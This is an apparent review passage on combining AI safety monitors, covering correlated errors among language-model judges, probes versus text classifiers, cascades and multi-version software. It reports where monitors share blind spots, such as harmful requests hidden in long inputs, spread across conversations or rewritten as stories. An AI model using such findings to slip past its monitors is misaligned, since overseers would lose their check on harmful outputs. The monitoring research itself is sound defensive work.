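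Shared false alarms have a large effect when harm is rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) analyses this effect using the likelihood ratio, which is a monitor's catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by this ratio, and the ratios of independent monitors multiply. Each monitor in the million-output example has a ratio of 0.6/0.001, or 600. A flag from one of them makes an output about 6% likely to be harmful, and flags from two independent ones make it 97% likely. If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.3, and so do their false alarms, two flags make harm only 13% likely. The second flag then multiplies the odds by 2.4 instead of 600, because the monitors share about 300 false alarms instead of the one expected if they were independent.

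In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic to it. Together they used a little under half the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for 77% of what they used.

A different arrangement sends the second monitor what the first let pass, and flags an output if either monitor does. This has the error rates of the any-flag rule, so it can recover the first monitor's misses. In one test in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), it raised the catch rate from 88.0% to 92.3% and the false-alarm rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. The second monitor had to read 58% of the requests, and it would have to read nearly all ordinary traffic, because the first monitor passes nearly all of it.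 The same paper warns that an earlier implementation combined the detections of this arrangement with the much lighter workload of sending on only flagged requests, although no single system has both.

A compromise is to run a second monitor only when the first monitor's score is inconclusive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds and a prompted language model that classifies the cases scoring between them. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two monitors' scores. For most of the language models they tried, this separated high-stakes from low-stakes conversations better than either monitor alone with the same compute. Using one fine-tuned model on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as using it on all of them.

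But half of the conversations in those tests were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. When one output in 10,000 is harmful, the median output is harmless. An operator who copied the rule unchanged would use the second monitor on outputs that nobody suspected, so the band has to lie around the flagging threshold instead.

The last stage is often a human reviewer, and then it matters whether referring an action to that person counts as catching it. One of Yang's judges answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. Counting those answers as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, and Yang had no data on how often a human reviewer would have stopped the action.

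## How often model judges make the same errors

Most of the worked examples so far use an error correlation of 0.3. Measured averages for language models mostly lie between about 0.25 and 0.5, so 0.3 is realistic and perhaps slightly low. But nearly all these measurements come from models that answer exam questions or judge other models' answers, and very few come from monitors that screen for harm.

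### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who proposed polarization.) They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

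When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Had they picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33% on HELM, where each has four. One pair on HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer, matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

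Pairs of models from the same developer matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. Accurate models also matched each other more often, even after adjusting for developer and architecture. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched its partners about 5.5 points more often.

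These match rates do not show how often two models are both wrong, which is all that matters for monitors that only flag or pass. Such a monitor can be wrong about an output in only one way, so two that both err always match. According to Gorbett and colleagues, the average pair in this study gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of all HELM questions and 17.7% of all Hugging Face questions. The Hugging Face figure was almost twice as high, despite the lower match rate, because its questions were harder and both models were wrong more often.

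Comparing the models with random choice also makes them look more alike than a fairer comparison would. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two unrelated models may both choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) uses a different baseline, taken from the statistics of psychological testing, in which each model has an ability and each combination of question and option has a difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation then disappears. This changes the explanation for the shared errors but not their number. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separately built versions fail together because of differences in difficulty, and a harmful output that every monitor misses gets through however hard it was to detect.

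Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with ratings they made themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the residuals (the differences from the human ratings) had a correlation of about 0.65. This correlation is the ρ in Breiman's theorem on averaged predictions. If the models were equally accurate and their ratings were right on average, averaging many of them would still leave about 65% of a single model's squared error. The true figure is probably lower, because any quirk in a human rating affects every model's residual and makes the models look more alike.

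The researchers used the same ratings to simulate firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, the correlation between models left about 20% of applicants without any interview, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. Many of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate, but the chance that 20 monitors all miss a harmful output is calculated the same way.

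### The trend with capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the two models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

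For two equally accurate monitors that only flag or pass, κ equals the error correlation ρ. The two monitors in the opening example both caught 837 of 1,000 harmful outputs and both missed 37, so they agreed on 87.4%. Independent monitors with 10% miss rates would agree on 82%, so κ is (0.874 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.3.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both of their sets of multiple-choice questions, κ rose with accuracy. κ was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so the trend may not have continued at the same pace.

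Models are also getting more accurate, so they can make fewer joint errors even as the correlation between their errors rises. If two models each err on 30% of items with a ρ of 0.3, both err on 15.3%. If both improve to a 10% error rate while ρ rises to 0.5, both err on 5.5%. The second model becomes a slightly worse check on the first, however, because it now errs on 55% of the items the first gets wrong, up from 51%.

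### Judges favour models like themselves

A judge's errors can also overlap with those of the model it judges. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to questions from a difficult exam-style test. The judges had no answer key, so they relied on their own knowledge. In a separate step, the researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

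Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good too. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

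The study does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks, but Kim and colleagues describe how it could. A judge that marks other models against its own answers accepts every wrong answer it would have given itself. In their data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

### Nine judges and their labels

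Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three of the four tests were about inference from short texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item in the three inference tests, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
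|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' answers made almost no difference to the correlation on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges.

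The panel never clearly beat its best judge, but it beat the average judge on MNLI, by 72.0% to 67.5%. An operator who lacks the labelled data to identify the best judge may therefore still gain from a vote.

The figure of about two effective votes describes the variance of the average vote, not how often all the judges err on the same item. Two independent judges with the panel's average error rate of 32.5% would both err on about 10.6% of MNLI items. That is about twice the 5.1% on which all nine real judges erred.

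Many of those shared errors are also open to dispute. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of them no label was chosen by half the people. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's supposedly wrong answer. In the third of items on which people agreed most, all nine judges were wrong on only 5 of 334 items (1.5%).

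Ambiguous labels explain only part of the measured correlation. They raise it because good judges who reject the same doubtful label all count as wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel's 2.67 effective votes still correspond to a correlation of about 0.30. The correlation was highest on RewardBench, where the correct answers do not come from polling people. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9% of the time.

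Kohli also tried to rule out shared difficulty as the explanation by simulating judges that erred independently but had the same error rates as the real ones at each of three levels of human disagreement. The simulated judges' majority vote was 94% accurate, compared with 72% for the real panel. Kohli concluded that difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. But human disagreement is a poor measure of difficulty for models, since most models may misjudge an item that people find obvious. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* estimates difficulty from the models' own answers and attributes much more of the correlation to it.

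### A majority vote on Colombian law

Newer models show the same gap between a panel and its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

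The average model scored 74.6%, almost ten points below the majority vote, and only four of the 15 models beat the vote. The researchers concluded that majority voting does not help, which is true in comparison with the best model. Correlated errors still make the vote much less accurate. If models with this average accuracy erred independently, a majority of them would be right on about 98% of the questions.

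At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively contain the answers but voting fails to recover them. The figure is weak evidence, because 15 models answering independently at random would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. Chen's results also suggest that the evidence is weak, since joint failures were much more common when the answer options were removed.

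The five questions that every model missed also do not necessarily reveal a shared gap in knowledge. For two of them, the correct option was a variant of "both" or "none of the above", which models tend to avoid. A third was about a document that the models had not received. The researchers call the fourth ambiguous and say that the fifth depends on a contested doctrine.

### Pairing models from different families

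Companies often choose models from different developers to make a panel more diverse. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer as Opus. But this comparison includes correct answers, and two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. Kohli's error correlations avoid that problem. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

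Gorbett and colleagues measured how much such differences affect joint errors. Fifteen open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judged whether claims from five datasets were true. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of false claims that both accepted. This share is the joint miss rate, with false claims in place of harmful outputs.

They also trained probes to tell true claims from false ones using each model's activations. One type, the mass-mean probe, compares an activation with the average for true claims and the average for false claims. The other uses logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier.

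| | Average error correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean probes, different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes, same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic probes, different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both types of probe, but it had little effect on joint errors, which rose slightly with logistic probes. The rise probably occurred because two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, logistic probes jointly accepted 8.4% of false claims whether or not the families matched, while the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs.

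The effect is so small because, in the formula for joint errors, correlation accounts for only about half of the joint error rate. Independent models with the same error rates would produce the rest. Lowering the correlation by a quarter therefore removes only about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who developed each model.

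Using another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with specialised decision models and finds that the two types' errors are correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they spent more effort on each judgment.

### Probes compared with text outputs

A probe reads the model's activations instead of its answer, so its errors might be less likely to match another model's. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of probes with pairs of text outputs on the same claims. The models accepted claims too readily, and at their usual thresholds two of them jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. The researchers therefore adjusted the thresholds so that each model's output accepted as many claims as the probe it was compared with.

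| | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Text outputs, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Probes made fewer joint errors than the matched outputs almost entirely because each probe was more accurate. Correlation contributed about as much to joint errors in both cases. The error correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched outputs, a difference that could be due to chance. Logistic probes had a clearly higher error correlation than their matched outputs.

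The comparison favours the probes on accuracy, because they learned from labelled examples and the models had no such training. It may disadvantage them on correlation, because both probes in a pair learned from the same examples. When the researchers trained the two probes on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes. Joint errors stayed about the same.

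These were pairs of probes. A probe paired with a text classifier could behave differently, as Cunningham and colleagues' results on jailbreaks suggest.

### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Measuring joint errors normally requires labelled data. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower limit that does not. Take one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must have accepted a false claim, and we can know this without comparing the numbers. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Therefore

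share of claim pairs where both models accept both claims ≤ share of false claims that both models accept

The researchers call the left side the consistency floor. Suppose two models read 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The joint error rate is 10%, and counting the 6 contradictions gives a floor of 6% without any labels.

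In this example, the other 4% stays hidden because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the researchers call a flip. A model that flips a pair is consistent, so without labels its answers can't be distinguished from correct ones. The researchers prove that no further analysis of unlabelled verdicts can raise the floor without an assumption about which claims are true. The share of pairs in which both models accept at least one claim in common sets an upper limit, but this was usually far too high to be useful.

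The share of joint errors that the floor accounts for depends on how the models err. With text outputs at their usual thresholds, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, largely because models biased toward answering yes often accept both claims. With this bias removed, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it was 5% to 77%, because such training makes a probe more consistent, so more of its remaining errors are flips.

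The method also depends on well-made pairs of claims. If both claims in a pair are true, the check counts an error when two models accept both, even though neither model is wrong. It would also miss the failure that matters most for safety monitors, in which two monitors consistently rate the same harmful output as harmless, because neither monitor contradicts itself.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify individual shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. A classifier trained on both models' activations ranked a shared error above a correctly accepted claim 82% of the time with mass-mean probes, but only about 64% of the time on datasets it had not seen. Using both models' activations was no better than using those of the better single model. Ranking the claims by how close the less confident probe was to its threshold placed the shared error higher 71% of the time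 with mass-mean probes and 77% with logistic ones, and required no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

### Joint misses among safety monitors

Few studies directly measure how often safety monitors miss the same harmful outputs. Most benchmarks report each monitor's errors separately, as Wu and colleagues do for 18 guardrail models, which doesn't show how much the errors overlap. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures how often several safety judges agree on the same material, but without ground-truth labels, so its results don't distinguish shared misses from shared correct verdicts.

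Alotaibi and Ahmed knew of no earlier measurement of the correlation between any two safeguards' failures. They tested seven safeguards and found no pair whose failures were clearly more correlated than those in two repeated tests of the unprotected model. The difficulty of the requests explained much of the overlap.

Yang provides the most direct count of shared errors among language-model judges, and found only one earlier study of this kind. Four judges, three Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5, read all 560 harmful agent actions mentioned earlier. If sending an action to a human reviewer counts as a miss, the error correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, with a median of 0.43. All four judges missed the same 19 actions (3.4%), whereas four independent judges with the same miss rates would be expected to miss fewer than one in common. If sending an action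 for review counts as catching it, the number missed by all four falls to five.

Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek on 431 of these actions. When referrals counted as misses, its misses had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges, so adding a judge from a new developer again added little independence. These correlations are close to Kohli's, which is some evidence that results from question answering carry over to safety judging. But people or models had written the actions for testing, nobody was trying to get past these particular judges, and all the judges worked from essentially the same instructions.

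A monitor can also miss the same harmful requests as the model it protects. Karne compared the verdicts of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, with the protected model's own refusals. At one level of wording, the model answered 340 of 647 harmful requests and refused 307. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. If each answered request counts as a miss by the model, the correlation between the model's errors and the monitor's is about 0.31. Both failed on about 50% of the requests, compared with 45% if their failures had been independent. The monitor's overall catch rate of about 14% therefore overstates how much protection it adds to the model's own refusals.

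## Why monitors share blind spots, and which combinations help

Yang's judges came from three developers and still missed many of the same harmful actions. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when many hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they did.

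### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of an older, heavily tested program.

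Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

Their counts also show how much a weak correlation matters when failures are rare. The average pair of programs failed together on 13 tests, about 36 times as many as expected if failures were independent, yet the error correlation with Breiman's weighting was only about 0.05. Voting still reduced failures by a factor of 19, since at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 of the million tests, compared with 702 for the average program. If failures had been independent, the reduction would have been more than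 six hundredfold.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. In a preliminary analysis, the common faults all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone, and the students named much the same parts as difficult. Alternatively, debugging may remove the unusual faults first and leave the common ones. That could happen with monitors too. If developers tune their monitors against the same public benchmark, the remaining misses will tend to be on outputs the benchmark lacks. Knight and Leveson guarded against a similar effect by giving each program its own set of 200 acceptance tests.

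Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. This fault made each of them fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail. Another fault was to overlook one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 tests that the second did.

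The experiment covered one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of multi-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the work.

### Outputs that are hard for any reader

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts shared failures whenever some inputs are harder than others. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of aircraft control software, which is harder to design for landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in calm air. An output may be hard for monitors to judge because only a specialist would recognise the harm, or because people disagree about whether it is harmful.

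Engineers who build redundant hardware estimate the share of component failures whose cause also disables the other components. This share ranges from 7% to 40% in data Littlewood cites. Two of Yang's language-model judges each missed about half of what the other missed, although some of that overlap would occur by chance.

Littlewood also gives an example of how common causes of failure require components to be more reliable. A system works if at least two of its three components work, and it must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands. With realistic common causes, each can fail on only about 0.5%.

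Littlewood was unsure whether the shared portion of failures stays constant as components improve. If shared faults are harder to remove than individual ones, that portion grows. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the shared portion grows for them too.

### Shared training examples and labels

Monitors trained on the same examples can share blind spots. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were trained only on short inputs. When the researchers hid harmful requests in very long inputs, a probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99.1% of them, and one that used a learned weighted average missed 87.9%. With miss rates this high, at least 87% of the requests must have escaped both probes, regardless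 of how correlated their errors were.

Adding long examples to the second probe's training cut its miss rate to 1.3%. Another probe, trained only on short examples, had a miss rate of just 3.0% because it scored small stretches of text and used the highest score. A short harmful passage can produce a high maximum even in a long text, where it barely changes the average. The lack of long training examples therefore became a shared blind spot only for probes that combined their scores in a similar way.

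Monitors can also share blind spots because they learned from the same labels, which is harder to notice. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their training conversations and to label both the training and the test data. Suppose a labeller marks 3% of harmful outputs as harmless, and every monitor learns to do the same. The monitors then miss 3% of harmful outputs, but their measured miss rate is zero if the same labeller labelled the test data. McKenzie and colleagues compared some of GPT-4o's labels with human ones and found substantial agreement, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

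### Shared definitions of harm

When monitors follow the same written policy on what counts as harm, anything the policy leaves out can become a blind spot for all of them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences from the web through four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guard models of about the same size.

The filters look for slurs, sexual vocabulary or toxic language, and 257,210 of the sentences passed all of them. Llama Guard 3 classified some of these as unsafe, about 69% of them for reasons of intellectual property or privacy, which none of these filters is built to detect. More filters of the same kind would not help with such sentences.

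The guard models follow different policies. Stranisci and colleagues measured how much their verdicts agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The researchers connect this to Llama Guard's policy, which comes from Meta's usage rules and emphasizes intellectual property and privacy. The models also had different developers and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the policy.

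A second monitor helps if its policy covers harm that the operator wants to stop and the first monitor's policy leaves out. Low agreement between the two does not show that the second catches such harm, because they may disagree when they look for different things. An operator worried about cyberattacks, for example, gains nothing from flags about copyright.

Guard models with different policies also raised similar false alarms. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people (38% versus 22% for Llama Guard, 48% versus 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% versus 44% for Qwen3Guard). In a smaller sample, human annotators would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged, so many of the flags were probably false alarms. However, the annotators agreed only moderately, and the researchers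 had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

### What the monitors can see

*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes functional diversity, the practice of making backup systems differ as much as possible in their inputs and working principles. For example, an aircraft may have several speed instruments that rely on different physical effects. Pairing a probe that reads activations with a classifier that reads text follows the same idea.

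Giving monitors different inputs doesn't help if none of the inputs contains enough evidence. Anthropic's earlier safeguard had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Some exchanges were recognisably harmful only when the two parts were read together, so both classifiers could miss them. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. They then offered rewards for finding weaknesses. Testers found 13 serious ones in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. The counts are small, and the new classifier was also larger than the old answer classifier, so reading both parts together may not explain all of the improvement.

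Altering the input slightly and running the same monitor again takes fewer resources. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment that did this with Knight and Leveson's programs. After an input caused a failure, the chance that a slightly changed version would also cause one ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. Kohli's results for language-model judges are discouraging, since rewording the prompt barely changed the error correlation. Rewording the output being judged might have a larger effect.

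### Deliberately different methods

Knight and Leveson let their programmers work as they liked and relied on chance to make the programs different. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, studied what happens when teams must use different methods. Under their model, which gives the covariance formula used earlier, programs developed with different methods can fail together less often than independent programs would.

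Suppose text classifiers miss 18% of one half of the harmful outputs and 2% of the other half, while probes do the opposite. Each kind misses 10% overall. If monitors' errors are independent within each half, two classifiers both miss 1.64% of outputs, more than the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall. A classifier and a probe both miss only 0.36%.

Mixing offers some protection even when the covariance is positive. For each output, let θ_A be the share of classifiers that miss it and θ_B the share of probes that do. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, and expanding the square gives

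E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])/2

The left side of the inequality is the joint miss rate of a mixed pair, and the right side is the average of the joint miss rates of two classifiers and of two probes. An operator who doesn't know which kind is better therefore does at least as well, on average, by mixing as by picking one kind at random. If the operator does know, two of the better kind may be preferable. For example, if the joint miss rate is 3.7% for two classifiers and 8.8% for two probes, the inequality guarantees only that a mixed pair's joint miss rate is at most 6.25%.

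Littlewood and Miller describe a development method as a series of decisions, and they show that different decisions are likely to lead to different failures. They found the best way to spread the differences among the versions for certain systems that need only one version to work, just as an any-flag ensemble needs only one monitor to catch harm. They found no simple rule for systems that need two of three versions to work, as a majority vote does.

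Google DeepMind's results give a rough idea of whether real monitors come close to a negative covariance. The table compares the researchers' chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Type of harmful request | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Inside a very long input | 3.0% | 6.1% |
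| Spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten automatically as a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does better on two types and the language model on two others, so each could cover some of the other's weaknesses. But the two types that are hardest for the probe are also the hardest for the language model. If all five types were equally common and the monitors erred independently within each type, they would both miss the same 2.7% of requests. Multiplying their average miss rates gives only 1.9%, so their miss rates covary positively across types. The results do not include how often both monitors miss the same request within each type, so the actual joint miss rate could be higher or lower than 2.7%.

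### A probe alongside a text classifier

The best evidence for mixing two kinds of monitor comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two text classifiers, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of that size. They tested the monitors, alone and in pairs, on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work had never been used in training. They set the threshold for each monitor or pair to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, so all had the same false alarm rate.

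Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let the fewest harmful exchanges through, far fewer than either monitor alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped only modestly. This fits the probe's relatively low correlation with the larger classifier, mentioned earlier. The probe added something new even though all three monitors had learned from the same collection of examples and the probe's labels came from a third text classifier.

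The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they tested it on, which favours every pair over the single monitors. This probably matters little for the best pair, because equal weights did nearly as well. The small number of failures in the test is a bigger concern. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attempts, at most about 100 exchanges, and the best pair let through fewer.

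The correlation compares how two monitors rank all the jailbreak attempts, including those they catch easily, so it doesn't measure shared misses. Two monitors could rank most attempts differently and still give low scores to the same few harmful ones. The pair's higher detection rate is more direct evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other.

Anthropic's production system takes a weighted average of the probe (0.55) and a Haiku 4.5 classifier (0.45). Testers found one serious weakness in it over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries. An earlier system with two text classifiers had five in 569,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 1.7, so finding one is no real evidence of an improvement. The production system does clearly need less computation, about an eighth as much as the earlier one, though its refusal rate is slightly higher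 than the earlier system's 0.036%.

### Monitors built on the same model

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, combined several monitoring methods and gained almost nothing. All the methods used the same version of GPT-4o. In one, they asked the model whether a passage contained, say, harassment, and used its answer. In others, they trained a probe on the model's activations, either while it read the passage normally or after they had asked it the question. They also trained the probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at a time.

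Asking the question first improved an ordinary probe, and so did using the autoencoder's features, but doing both worked about as well as using the features alone. Tillman and Mossing also trained a small classifier on both the probe's score and the model's own answer, but it did not substantially outperform the better of the two. They concluded that the weaker method contained no signal that the stronger one lacked.

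One explanation is that all these methods draw on the same model. If GPT-4o does not represent a passage as harassment, neither its answer nor a probe on its activations is likely to flag the passage. In Anthropic's best pair, by contrast, the probe and the text classifier used different models.

McKenzie and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their probe read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Combining the probe with a different language model generally helped, even when that model was a worse monitor than the probe. Only Llama-3.3-70B itself did not benefit. But it was also the strongest monitor in the test, so the probe may have been too weak to add anything.

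Google DeepMind's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash may be a counterexample, because the probe read Gemini's own activations. Running Gemini only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Gemini on everything. But the error bars overlapped widely, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain.

A difference in measurement may also explain why Tillman and Mossing found so little. They measured how well each method ranks harmful passages above harmless ones across all thresholds, using a harassment test set with only 149 positive examples. Cunningham and colleagues measured detection at a very low false-alarm rate. A second monitor could help a lot at that threshold while hardly changing the overall ranking. None of these studies kept the two methods fixed and changed only whether they shared a model, which would settle the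 question.

### Different designs, same errors

Monitors may share blind spots even when they use different models and different designs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same material, including essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, against the same written criteria.

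The researchers took the 84 errors on rating scales about which Jev was most confident and checked the three language models' answers on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, an estimated 50.3% would have done so, based on how often each language model gave that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same correct rating. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

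Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, because human raters had disagreed about most of the items on which Jev was confidently wrong. Shared training labels may also contribute, since the Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as the OpenAI judge in the test. The developers of Jev and of the language models do not disclose their training data.

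This overlap left little to gain from combining judges. The researchers used Jev's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and sent the remaining cases to a language model. Even with the threshold chosen on the test data, the best such system was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Combining the votes of several judges did no better.

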